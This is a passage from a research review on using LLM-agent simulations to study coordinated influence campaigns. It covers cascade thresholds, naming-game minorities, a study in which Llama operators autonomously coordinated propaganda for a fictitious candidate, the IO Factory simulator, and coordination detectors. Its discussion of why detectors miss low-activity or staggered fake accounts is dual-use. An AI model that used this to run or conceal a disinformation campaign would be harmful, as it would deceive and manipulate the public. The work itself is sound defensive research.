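The predictions were close to the simulation results. On the denser random network, the full simulations tipped at seed fractions between 5.9% and 20.6%, depending on the post, compared with a predicted 5.8% to 21.1%. On the network with hubs, the predictions were slightly too low, at 4.4% to 13.3% compared with 5.6% to 14.7% in the simulations. The researchers attribute differences near the tipping point to the small size of the simulated networks. The post about the police also spread a little earlier than its measured response implied. Sampling error might explain this,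 because 200 queries leave a standard error of up to 0.035 in each value of f.

The researchers acknowledge that they had good reason to expect this agreement. The agents could respond only to the post, m and k, and the measurements recorded all three. The comparison confirms that the theory works when the response is known, but it provides little evidence about agents with memories, personas or private goals. The errors that appeared when the researchers left out an agent's degree are more informative.

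### Why an average response misleads

Measuring one response curve and using it for every agent would take much less computation. To test this shortcut, Baumann and Starnini expressed each measured curve as a function of the fraction of contacts sharing, then averaged the curves over all the degrees in a network. They then simulated agents that all followed the average.

For most posts and networks, the average response predicted cascades that were too large or started too easily. In the network with hubs, 71% of agents have three to five contacts, and only 11% have ten or more. But the average counts each degree once, however many agents have it, and those 11% have many different degrees, so they supply 94% of its weight. The average agent therefore behaves like a hub. For "Migration must be limited", it has a 50% chance of sharing when 20% of its contacts have shared, while agents with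 three to five contacts need 37–46%. Seeds making up 1% of the network or less were enough to start a global cascade with the average response, compared with 4–13% with the full response.

The exception is the gun-rights post on the sparse network, where the average response underestimates the cascade by as much as half of the network. Most agents there have very few contacts, and one sharer among three contacts persuades an agent 82% of the time. The average response gives only 45% at the same fraction because it includes agents with more contacts, which a single sharer rarely persuades. Under the full response, the post comes close to meeting Watts's cascade condition. Each new sharer persuades 0.79 others on average at the start, compared with 0.03 to 0.33 for the other posts, and seeding 1.6% of the network is enough for the post to reach about 73% of agents.

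Changing the weights reduces the error but does not remove it. With the simple average, the predicted final size of the cascade was off by an average of 14% of the network. The error fell to 9% when each degree counted in proportion to the number of agents with it, and to 7.6% when each agent counted in proportion to its degree. The error disappears if every agent has the same degree. It grew to between 17% and 30% when the researchers made degrees more unequal while keeping the average at seven. The size and direction of the error depend on the post, so the shape of the network alone is not enough to correct it.

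A response curve measured in one large group does worse. Baumann and Starnini applied the curve for 155 contacts to every agent. When they matched agents by the fraction of contacts sharing, a seed of 0.5% set off a global cascade for every post on every network, because one sharer among three contacts would be a very large fraction for an agent with 155 contacts. When they matched agents by the number of contacts sharing, the post barely spread, because an agent with three contacts can never see a dozen sharers.

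Measuring every degree is impractical on a real platform. At 200 queries per combination, an account that follows 10,000 others would need two million queries for its degree alone. A researcher would have to measure some degrees and estimate the rest, but it is unclear whether the responses are regular enough for that.

### Comparison with people

Baumann and Starnini cite two findings about human users. On Skype, the fraction of a person's contacts who had to adopt the service before that person did not appear to depend on how many contacts the person had, which fits a fixed-fraction rule. On Twitter, highly connected users were less likely to share any given message because they divided their attention among more incoming messages, which suggests they may be even harder to persuade than a fixed-fraction rule implies. Both findings conflict with the results for mistral:7b, where the required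 fraction falls sharply as the number of contacts rises.

If the human findings apply to reposting political claims, a simulation that uses this model for ordinary users will make hubs too easy to persuade. It may then exaggerate both the danger of a campaign and the benefit of protecting hubs. The comparison is loose because adopting Skype is a bigger decision than reposting a sentence, and the Twitter result partly reflects posts that users never noticed. The LLM agents could not miss a post, since every query contained one along with an exact count of its supporters.

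The prompt may explain part of the difference. An agent instructed to maximise engagement has reason to treat 20 supporters as better evidence of popularity than two, whatever the size of its feed. Describing sharers as supporters also leaves out people who repost something to mock it. Other researchers, whose work on group size appears below, found that language models strongly prefer the answer "yes" to "no". That preference could lower the measured thresholds, but it cannot dominate here, because mistral:7b almost always answered NO when few contacts had shared the post.

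The simulations also leave out the operator and the moderator, and defenders care about both. The seeds were random agents that shared once, so no operator chose targets, replaced accounts or reacted to failure. No moderator removed or labelled anything. Baumann and Starnini suggest testing changes to how the platform displays popularity, but they did not run this test. The same method could measure how showing the number of sharers, the fraction or neither alters f and the resulting cascade.

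### Larger models and larger groups

The closest tests on larger models concern agreement rather than sharing. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) started each agent in a group with one of two meaningless opinions, named with random letters. At each step, one agent received a list of all the others and their opinions, and chose which opinion to support. The agents had no memory.

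Let d be the lead of an opinion, meaning the fraction of agents who support it minus the fraction who do not. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose the opinion followed the same curve:

P = ½ [1 + tanh(βd)]

The parameter β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose 60% of the group supports an opinion, so d is 0.2. An agent with β = 1 chooses that opinion about 60% of the time, so the majority does not grow. With β = 3, the agent chooses it 77% of the time, and the group moves towards agreement.

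For most models, β fell as the group grew. Full agreement within a reasonable time needs a β of about half the natural logarithm of the group size, which is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The largest group that could reliably agree was therefore about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The researchers compare these figures with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 relationships. The comparison is weak because maintaining relationships is a different task from agreeing on a random letter.

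Baumann and Starnini say that their result agrees with this one, and it partly does. If 20% of a group supports an opinion, an agent with β = 3 chooses it 3% of the time, and an agent with β = 1 chooses it 23% of the time. β is lower in larger groups, so agents in them are more likely to join a small minority, just as mistral:7b was more likely to share a post when 20 of its 100 contacts had shared it than when two of ten had. But this curve always gives even odds when the group is evenly split, so it cannot explain why the fraction needed for even odds fell to about a tenth for agents with 152 contacts.

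Researchers disagree about why β falls. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit on group size to perception, citing evidence that language models represent large quantities on a compressed scale. De Marzo and colleagues found no major drop in performance when models only had to count entries in lists of different lengths, which suggests that miscounting is not the whole explanation. The re-analysis gives a limit of about 50 agents for Llama 3 70B, rather than 30. At least part of this difference probably comes from definitions, because the re-analysis places the limit where β falls to 1, a weaker requirement than the one above.

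Agreement also depends on the task. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a number by exchanging messages. The agents had no stake in which number won, but they often failed to agree, and larger groups failed more often. A few hostile agents made failure more likely, mostly by stalling the discussion rather than by steering it to a bad number. It may therefore be easier for an operator to prevent a group of agents from reaching a decision than to choose the decision for them.

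### Committed minorities

An influence campaign resembles a minority that never changes its position. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies such minorities with a naming game like the one in Centola's experiment with people. Randomly paired agents gain 100 points if they choose the same name and lose 50 if they do not. In most runs, each agent sees only its own last five rounds, and the prompt does not mention a wider group.

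Groups of 24 agents settled on a shared name without central direction, and three of the four models did so within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also succeeded. The groups favoured particular names even when individual agents had no initial preference. Llama 3.1 70B, choosing between Q and M with no history, picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance, but all 40 groups ended up using M.

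The preference appeared only once agents had a history, so testing single agents with empty memories would have missed it. Agents that had played M and then Q, failing to match both times, returned to M 85% of the time. Those that had played Q and then M, also failing both times, returned to Q only 45% of the time. Repeated across the group, this difference decided the outcome.

Ashery and colleagues then started groups in full agreement on one name and added agents that always used the other. The table shows how many of these added agents it took to convert everyone else.

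| Model | Group size | To overturn the weaker name | To overturn the stronger name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

The stronger name is the one groups tended to choose when they started from nothing. Groups running Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents. The range from 0 to 67% includes the 25% that Centola and colleagues found in people, but it is so wide that the human figure is a poor guide to any particular model. Some of the variation may come from the set-up, because the experiments with Llama 3 70B used larger groups than those with the other models, a memory of three rounds instead of five, and three runs each instead of ten.

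The difference between the two columns matters for simulated campaigns. If the model playing the users already leans towards a position, a handful of operator accounts can appear to persuade the whole network, though the same accounts might achieve nothing for the opposite position. A matched baseline without the campaign would reveal a drift that happens anyway, as with Llama 3.1 70B, but not how much of the operators' success depended on pushing in the direction the model favoured. Researchers should therefore also run the campaign for the opposite position.

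### Larger models on networks

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) moved the naming game onto networks of 10,000 agents. Each agent chose one word from a pair such as "tall" and "short". They used complete tables of responses for four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) rather than querying a model at every step. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) had already measured these responses for every possible memory of five rounds.

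This gives every agent the same response regardless of its degree. That shortcut failed for sharing, but it is more reasonable in the naming game, because agents meet one partner at a time and never learn how many contacts they have.

On the network with the most pronounced hubs, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn an established word was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the positions with the fewest links. The order was the same for all four models, but individual cases varied widely. Some conventions collapsed by themselves, and a few changed only when every agent was committed.

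The degrees in the paper suggest an explanation. Each interaction uses a random link, so an agent with ten times as many links takes part in ten times as many conversations. The top 2.5% of agents average about 55 links, compared with 8.6 for the whole network, so they hold about 16% of all link ends. A random 16% of agents holds the same share, and the least connected 35% hold about 17%. In all three cases, the committed agents account for roughly one sixth of the conversation. If this explanation is right, an operator could replace a few popular accounts with many obscure ones that took part in as many exchanges overall.

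This result is consistent with SimSoM, in which targeting hubs reduced the damage. SimSoM's operators tried to get popular accounts to follow them, whereas the committed agents here are the popular accounts themselves.

Conventions were usually easier to overturn in networks than in a group where any agent could meet any other, but the models differed. With random placement, the median share needed to overturn GPT-4o's stronger word fell from 17% in the fully connected group to 12% when every agent had four contacts. For Llama 3.1 70B, it rose from 24% to 31%.

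*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) reaches a very different conclusion with eight small models, including a version of Mistral 7B. The experiments measured a model's confidence in a claim before and after it was shown a peer's view. Models sometimes moved away from the peer's view, or past it to a more extreme position. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on these measurements, network connectivity explained almost none of the variation in outcomes. For four of the eight models, the simulated groups became confident in false claims on every network.

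The findings on whether a network's shape matters probably conflict largely because belief and sharing spread differently. In Dhayalkar's simulations, each exchange can push belief in the direction of the model's bias, so the group drifts that way however its members are connected. But a post can reach an agent only through a contact who has shared it, so its spread depends on those links. A researcher simulating a campaign therefore has to decide whether to measure belief or sharing before concluding whether the network's shape matters.

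Model size does not reliably predict how any of these results would change. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. One model classified a text, for example as sarcastic or literal, and then reconsidered after seeing another model's opposite answer and explanation. On a scale from 0 (no influence) to 1 (the largest possible shift), most pairs scored above 0.5, and small models could shift much larger models' answers. Gemma 27B was the most easily swayed of the larger models, with average scores of 0.78 to 0.89 on the three tasks, although its answers were very consistent on its own. GPT-OSS 20B averaged only 0.28 on sarcasm.

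The thresholds measured for mistral:7b therefore cannot simply be scaled up to a current model. Influence also depended on whether an agent's peer ran the same model. With a peer running a different model, GPT-OSS 20B was harder to sway and Llama 70B was easier to sway. A response measured among copies of one model could therefore be wrong, even for that model, on a platform where agents run on several models.

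## Language-model operators promoting a fictitious candidate

In the experiments above, seeds shared a post once and committed agents always repeated the same name, so neither could react to events as a real operator would. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) used language models to control both a campaign's accounts and its audience on a simulated platform modelled on X. The researchers, from the University of Southern California (USC), the University of Naples Federico II and Northwestern University, first posted the study in October 2025. They asked whether operators would coordinate without human direction, and how much the operators would need to know about each other to do so.

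### Ten operators and 40 users

The main version has 50 agents, all running on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten are operators and 40 are simulated users, whose profiles come from real Twitter accounts active in the 2020 US election. Half of the users lean towards the campaign's views and half lean against them. In each of 50 time steps, an agent receives up to 100 posts, half from accounts it follows and half chosen at random from other accounts. It can post, comment, re-share, follow or stay silent, and it remembers its earlier interactions.

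The operators have instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they know at the start. Ballon (2026) describes the candidate as fictitious in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, the university's article about the research. The researchers ran ten simulations under each of three conditions.

- **Goal only.** Each operator knows the objective but not who the other operators are.
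- **Known teammates.** Each operator also receives the names of the other nine.
- **Strategy sessions.** Operators know their teammates, and every five steps they review the campaign's results and propose three recommendations each. A separate agent ranks the proposals by popularity and sends the top five to everyone.

### Coordination in each condition

When the operators were given only the goal, 83% of their re-shares were of other operators' posts. This share was 96% when they knew who their teammates were and 95% when they had strategy sessions. The share of their comments that went to other operators was 47%, 64% and 73% in the same three conditions.

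The first figure is already far above the 18% or so that random choices would give, since other operators make up nine of the 49 accounts an operator could re-share. The operators had no list of names in this condition, but they could probably recognise each other by the hashtag, since at first nobody else used it.

| Measure | Goal only | Known teammates | Strategy sessions | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
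| Density of links | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Reciprocity | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.39–0.41 |
| Similarity of posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Overlap in re-shares | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The first three columns of figures describe the operators, and the last describes the simulated users. Density is the fraction of possible links between group members that exist, where a link means that one member has commented on or re-shared the other's posts. Reciprocity measures how often these links run both ways. Similarity compares the meaning of posts, with 1 for identical meaning. Overlap compares the sets of posts that two agents re-shared, giving less weight to posts that many agents re-shared. Without that weighting, two agents who each re-shared three posts and had one in common would have an overlap of about a third.

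Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates produces coordination nearly as strong as planning together. This is accurate for whom the operators interact with, but less accurate for what they write and re-share. Knowing teammates accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.05 rise in similarity and 0.03 of the 0.08 rise in overlap.

Strategy sessions also could not increase density much, because operators who knew their teammates already interacted with about eight of the other nine. A larger simulation avoids this limit. It has 100 operators and 400 users over 300 steps, and each agent has a 4% chance of acting at each step. Density was 0.028 when operators knew only the goal, 0.044 when they knew their teammates, and 0.048 when they held strategy sessions. Each operator therefore had about three partners in the first condition and between four and five in the other two. Knowing teammates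 still produced four fifths of the increase in density, but only a third of the increase in overlap, which rose from 0.28 to 0.32 and then 0.40. The researchers appear to have run the larger simulation only once per condition.

The paper's p-values for similarity and overlap, which are below 0.001, should be treated with some caution. They come from comparing all pairs of posts or agents, but pairs from the same simulation are not independent, because the agents have influenced each other. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested this problem directly in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. They gave copies of one model a personality questionnaire before and after 30 rounds of conversation about an unrelated topic, a budget. The copies' answers shifted more than those of copies that had the same instructions but no conversation. They conclude that each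 interacting group counts as a single observation.

By that standard, the USC experiment has ten observations per condition. The rise in re-shares among operators from 83% to 96% still looks reliable, because the standard deviations were only 8 and 2 percentage points. The rise in overlap from 0.27 to 0.30 is less certain, because the standard deviations were 0.03 and 0.04.

### A list of names and an order

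The paper attributes the change in the second condition to "simply revealing" who the teammates are. However, the prompt for that condition, given in the appendix, also includes instructions that operators "must actively coordinate" and that coordination "is not optional". Some of the rise from 83% to 96% may therefore come from these instructions. The paper does not report a run with the names but without the instructions, which would separate the two effects.

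The comparison between known teammates and strategy sessions is cleaner because both conditions use the same prompt. It suggests that when operators are told to support named teammates, further planning does little to increase their mutual support.

A guessing game in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) gives another reason to think the wording matters. The agents could not communicate directly, and by default they showed little coordinated alignment. Giving each agent a persona made them consistently different from one another. Strong group-level coordination appeared when the agents had an instruction to think about what others might do as well as a persona. This happened with GPT-4.1, Llama-70B and Gemini, but Llama-8B largely failed to coordinate. The game is very different from a political campaign, but it indicates that a short instruction can change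 how a group coordinates.

### Seeds that respond to one another

Operators in the USC simulation often re-share a post because a teammate wrote it or has already re-shared it. One operator's explanation was that the post had "already gained engagement from several teammates". This behaviour breaks the cascade models' assumptions of independence. Watts's seeds act without any influence from others, and Gleeson and Cahalane's equations treat an agent's contacts as independent.

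SimSoM has an extreme version of this behaviour built in, since its operators follow only one another and so can reshare only one another's posts. The LLM operators could reshare anyone's posts, but they came close to doing the same once they knew who their teammates were.

For example, a user might follow ten operators that each have a 30% chance of sharing a particular post. If the operators decide independently, the number of sharers varies around three. If they all make the same decision, all ten share it 30% of the time and none share it the other 70%. The average is three in both cases, but the user's chance of seeing enough sharers differs.

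| Sharers the user needs to see | Chance if operators are independent | Chance if they act as one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 97% | 30% |
| At least 5 | 15% | 30% |
| At least 8 | 0.2% | 30% |

A model that assumes independent seeds will therefore underestimate the spread of a coordinated campaign when users need to see several sharers before they share a post, and overestimate it when one is enough. The operators in the experiment were between these extremes, since they re-shared some of the same posts but also many different ones. A researcher could allow for this by measuring one response function for how operators respond to teammates and another for how users respond to everyone.

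Orlando and colleagues found no significant difference between the conditions in how many times users saw the hashtag before adopting it, or in how long they took. Users who agreed with the campaign adopted the hashtag after little exposure, while opponents needed much more. These results fit a model in which coordination changes how often users see a message but not how many exposures they need before adopting it.

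In another simulation, *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) similarly found that a message from several sources had no reliable advantage over one from a single source when total exposure was the same. This result also comes from LLM agents, and people may give several sources more weight.

### How far the campaign spread

Coordination had a smaller effect on the simulated users than on the operators. Users re-shared each operator post an average of 0.75 times when the operators knew only the goal, 1.02 times when they knew their teammates and 1.19 times when they held strategy sessions. Users commented about 0.33 times per post in every condition. The operators' audience did not become more diverse, so the extra re-shares did not come from a noticeably broader group of users.

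The average cascade grew from 3.74 posts to 4.22 and then 4.37. These totals include operators' re-shares and comments as well as users', so some of the growth comes from operators amplifying their own campaign.

The hashtag figures are the weakest part of the results. The hashtag appeared in 42% of original posts when the operators had only the goal, 47% when they knew their teammates and 54% when they held strategy sessions. These percentages appear to include the operators' own posts, so they are a poor measure of how widely other users adopted the hashtag. The 42% figure also has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, far more than the 5-point difference between the first two conditions. The averages and standard deviations are identical to those in the October 2025 draft, which used three runs per condition instead of ten. Most of the coordination measures changed slightly between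 the two versions, so the hashtag figures may therefore come from the original three runs.

### Traces for a detector

The researchers told Ballon that platforms should look less at individual posts and more at how accounts behave together. They suggest looking for accounts that share the same content, quickly reinforce one another or push nearly identical stories despite having no obvious connection.

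The overlap in re-shares is a promising trace, because it was about three times as high among operators as among users. But detectors can measure it only in accounts with enough activity. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) describes a detector that ignores accounts linked to fewer than five distinct items, such as hashtags or re-shared accounts. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) excludes users with fewer than ten relevant activities, and acknowledges that this removes some coordinated users. In the 500-agent simulation, an operator acted only about 12 times on average, and not every action was a re-share, so many operators could fall below such limits.

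Similar text is harder to interpret. The operators' posts scored 0.86 for similarity when the operators knew only the goal, so the measure mostly reflects a shared purpose. Genuine supporters of a candidate also share a purpose and often use the same hashtag. The simulated users in the comparison had no candidate to promote, so the comparison doesn't show how often a text detector would mistake a real grassroots campaign for a fake one.

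The Telegram tests by Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest that such mistakes could be common. Their semantic detector compares the meaning of posts. When each fake channel promoted its claim once a day instead of four times, the ten channels ranked most suspicious included at most one fake channel on average. Catching 80% of the fake channels in one such campaign meant wrongly flagging 17% of genuine channels, including 29% of those that aggregate open-source intelligence but none of the eight Israeli channels.

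The USC experiment provides little evidence about the operators' timing. The paper describes their amplification as more synchronised, but its overlap measure does not account for when a re-share happened. Two operators who re-share the same post 40 steps apart get the same score as two who do it together. In the Telegram tests, timing detectors failed once fake channels staggered their posts. It remains unknown whether LLM operators would post close together without being instructed to.

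A successful campaign can also cause a detector to flag ordinary accounts. In Antonakaki and Ioannidis's simulated version of Telegram, between 10 and 15 ordinary channels per run restated the campaign's claims after some of the fake channels entered ordinary channels' feeds. The semantic detector flagged several of these ordinary channels as suspected members of the campaign. A platform that banned every flagged account would punish some of the users the campaign had persuaded, so reducing those accounts' reach or having people review them would be safer.

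Simulated operators can still help train detectors. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a detector on simulated agents that learned to avoid it. When tested on campaigns by actors it had never seen, the detector scored 0.81 on a scale that combines missed and false detections, compared with 0.62 for the alternative. But Antonakaki and Ioannidis's detectors all failed when LLMs also wrote the ordinary posts, because the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike than real ones. Testing a detector on simulated campaigns inserted into real data is therefore safer than testing it in a wholly simulated network.

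### From 50 agents to a real platform

The audience is the main obstacle to applying the results about spread. In the Telegram simulation, LLM-run channels forwarded the same popular posts too often, and 3.2% of cascades reached four or more channels, compared with 1.1% in the real data. That simulation used a different model and platform, but the USC users could also tend to converge on the same posts.

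The size of the campaign also matters. Operators make up a fifth of the accounts in both the 50-agent and the 500-agent versions. Half of each user's feed is drawn at random from accounts the user does not follow, so operators reach many users without gaining followers. If everyone posted equally often, operators would write about a fifth of these random posts, whereas ten operators on a platform with a million users would write one in 100,000. A feed of up to 100 posts also leaves out little in a network of 50 accounts, while SimSoM's users see only 15 posts, so operators there have to compete for space.

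These problems matter less for the findings about coordination, which depend mainly on the model that runs the operators. That model, Llama 3.3 70B, dates from December 2024, and far more capable models now exist. Orlando and colleagues found that smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, often struggled to write campaign posts that fitted the context. Newer models would probably do at least as well as the 70B model if they accepted the task, but the paper reports full results for only one model. It also covers only one hashtag, and no moderator ever removed a post or suspended an account. Larger simulators such as *IO Factory* (2026) can compare interventions.

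The researchers acknowledge most of these limits and present their results as comparisons between conditions rather than estimates of real-world impact. Luca Luceri, a co-author, was more forceful in Ballon's article. He said that automated coordination is "already technically possible", but stressed that the study was only a simulation. The experiment supports his claim about what the operators can do. Whether such campaigns change public opinion is a separate question, which DiResta (2026) treats as unresolved in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*.

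Orlando and colleagues plan to calibrate their operators with data from verified campaigns, which would make the simulated attack more realistic. They also want to learn which kinds of users are most susceptible to coordinated influence. That will require similar data about the audience, since otherwise the answer could reflect just how Llama plays different personas.

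## IO Factory and campaigns with up to 100,000 simulated users

The ten LLM operators that promoted a fictitious candidate coordinated well, but the experiment gave only weak evidence about their effect on the audience. *IO Factory*, by Lukasz Olejnik and six co-authors, presents a much larger simulator of the same name that gives every simulated user an opinion score and logs each exposure that might change it. Three of the seven also co-wrote the *Science* article that called for simulations of AI swarms.

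The main runs had 10,000 simulated users and 1,000 operator accounts, and the evidence about opinions comes from these runs. A further run with 100,000 users and 10,000 operators was meant to show that the software works at that size.

### The platform underneath

The campaigns run on OASIS, an open-source social media simulator that Yang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *OASIS* (2024). OASIS supplies the accounts, the follower graph, the posts, comments and likes, the feeds, the timestamps and a log of each account's actions. In its original form, a recommender fills each agent's feed with popular posts from accounts the agent follows and other posts that match its interests. An LLM then picks one of 21 actions for the agent, such as reposting, muting someone or doing nothing.

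OASIS was not designed for campaigns. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), which also builds on OASIS, notes that the default version does not support coordinated accounts, and adds shared channels and a group memory. IO Factory adds a campaign manager, rules about what operators may do at each stage, and the system that measures opinions.

Yang and colleagues compared OASIS with 198 real Twitter cascades, each involving 100 to 700 users. The simulated cascades had roughly the right number of participants, with a typical error of about 30%, but their chains of reposts were shorter than the real ones. In another test, they ran a million agents for 60 time steps. Ordinary users had a 1% chance of acting at each step, so they acted less than once on average. The number of agents in a simulation is therefore a poor measure of how much activity it contains.

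### From a post to a changed score

Suppose a campaign aims to lower trust in public institutions, and each simulated user has a trust score between 0 and 10. A post by an operator account can change a user's score in five steps.

1. The manager, an LLM with no public account, sends the operators private guidance. One operator's LLM decides to post and writes the text. The software checks that the rules allow the post, and OASIS stores it.
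2. The feed and search rules make the post visible to some users.
3. A user encounters the post. If the encounter meets the study's criteria, IO Factory creates an exposure record.
4. An LLM judge, a model with instructions to score text, compares the post with a written definition of trust in public institutions. It rates the post's relevance, stance and persuasiveness, and its own confidence.
5. A fixed formula converts these ratings into a change in the user's score, which can be zero.

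The LLM playing the user therefore does not determine whether the post was convincing. This arrangement lets a researcher trace a final result back to particular posts. It also separates the number of posts, the number of people who saw them, and the effect they had.

A campaign has ten phases. Operators start publishing campaign material in the fourth, after studying the population, drafting narratives and setting up their accounts. Near the end, the manager reviews progress and can send the campaign back to an earlier phase. The manager's reports include how far users' scores have moved. A real operator would have to estimate this from replies or surveys, so the simulated campaign may adapt better than a real one.

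### The update rule

The change in a user's score after one exposure is

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ.

The table explains each factor and gives invented values for a post that attacks public institutions.

| Factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Persuasiveness of the post, according to the judge | 0.6 |
| τ | The user's trust in the source | 0.5 |
| u | How readily this user changes their mind | 1 |
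| r | Discount for having seen the same post before | 1 |
| λ | How quickly this particular opinion can change | 0.5 |
| d | Direction in which the post pushes the score | −1 |
| γ | The judge's confidence in its reading | 0.8 |

The product is −0.12, so a user with a score of 5.00 drops to 4.88. The software keeps every score between 0 and 10.

If the user has already seen the post n times, r is ρⁿ, where ρ is a decay factor, but r never falls below a fixed minimum. With a decay factor of 0.5 and a minimum of 0.1, the second exposure lowers the score by 0.06, the third by 0.03, and every exposure from the fifth onwards by 0.012. Another hundred views would therefore lower the score by 1.2.

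The discount applies only to repeats of the same post. Two differently worded posts with the same ratings would lower the score by 0.24, whereas one post seen twice would lower it by 0.18. The rule gives an advantage to operators who reword their messages, which LLMs do easily. This advantage is an assumption of the model, and the equal-exposure experiments described earlier found no reliable advantage for a message from several sources.

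The formula also has no term for what a user's contacts believe. Contacts affect a user only through the posts they put in the user's feed, so users don't have thresholds like those in Watts's model. A user who distrusts a source moves less toward its position, whereas a real person might move away from it.

The paper lists "in the wrong direction" among the reasons why a relevant post may leave a score unchanged. If this means that posts defending institutions cannot raise trust in them, scores can move only towards the campaign's target, and counter-speech could not reverse the campaign's effect. Anyone using IO Factory to test a counter-campaign should first check whether scores can move both ways.

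### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Users also write posts and influence one another when there is no campaign. Each run with operators therefore has a matched baseline with the same users, platform settings and update rule but no operators or manager. Directional lift is the extra movement towards the campaign's goal:

L = q × [(campaign end − campaign start) − (baseline end − baseline start)]

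Here each term is the average score of all simulated users, and q is 1 if the campaign is meant to raise the score and −1 if it is meant to lower it. Suppose a campaign is meant to lower trust in institutions, and average trust falls from 6.00 to 5.40 with the campaign and from 6.00 to 5.74 without it. The changes are −0.60 and −0.26, so the difference is −0.34 and, because q is −1, the lift is 0.34. Comparing only the scores before and after the campaign would have attributed the full 0.60 drop to it.

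In other simulations, comparison with a baseline that had no campaign changed the conclusion. Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026), in *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*, ran three kinds of campaign among 1,000 agents. Agreement with a new story about immigration declined without any campaign, and a small campaign mainly slowed the decline. In a before-and-after comparison, that campaign would have appeared to fail. When operators amplified a view that was already popular, agreement rose, but most of the rise also happened in the baseline.

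In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) measured this drift for eight claims in groups of 30 LLM agents. Without a campaign, the groups moved towards rejecting false claims and accepting well-supported ones. When two sides campaigned against each other over the claim that childhood vaccination against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism, drift accounted for about two fifths of the raw change.

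Their experiment also shows that a baseline cannot correct for an LLM that fails to follow its instructions. The LLM assigned to promote the autism claim argued against it in 97% of its messages, which the researchers discovered only because they checked which side each message took. A positive lift suggests that IO Factory's operators mostly followed their instructions, but checking their posts in the same way would provide more direct evidence.

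Pairing runs also reduces noise, provided that the two runs in a pair tend to vary together. The variance of the average difference over M pairs is

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / M,

where A and B are the outcomes with and without the campaign. If each outcome has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the two have no connection, the bracket equals 0.02. With a correlation of 0.8 it equals 0.004, so a fifth as many pairs give the same precision.

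Starting both runs from the same random seed is not enough to achieve this. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, which the program uses in order. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the example of a simulated placebo vaccine. Checking whether the placebo works uses up one random number, so every later event gets a different number than it did in the run without the vaccine, and the epidemic takes another course even though the placebo did nothing. A content filter that checked posts at random and never removed any could have the same effect on a simulated platform.

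Their remedy is to calculate each random number from the identity of the event, such as "agent 12 opens the app at step 40". A related method in Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues' *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reduced the number of simulations needed more than tenfold in some applications. The gain will probably be smaller with LLM agents, because one operator post in a user's feed changes the prompt and can change everything the user writes afterwards. When the random numbers do not line up, averages over many pairs of runs are still valid, but comparisons of the same user across two runs are not.

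### What the campaigns achieved

IO Factory tested two campaigns with 13 matched pairs each. One tried to increase both support for eating insects and trust in Russia, and the other tried to decrease trust in public institutions. All the main runs used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google.

| Campaign's aim | Lift (points out of 10) | Exposures that changed a score | Changes per user |
|---|---|---|---|
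| More support for eating insects | 0.132 | 29.3% | About 15 |
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 | 33.5% | About 17 |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 | 90.4% | About 54 |

The last column is derived from the number of exposures the judge evaluated, which was about 495,000 for each of the first two aims and 597,000 for the third.

All three results are statistically significant at the 0.1% level. With only 13 pairs, nearly every pair must have moved in the intended direction to reach that level, so the campaigns had a reliable effect inside the simulator. The effect was small, between 1% and 3% of the scale.

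The average does not show how much opinion changes varied between users. About 49% of users had a recorded interaction involving an operator account. If only those users had changed their opinions, their average change would have been about 0.27 points for insects and 0.68 for institutions. The spread of final scores in the institutions campaign was 22% larger than in the baseline, which also suggests that the campaign moved some users much more than others.

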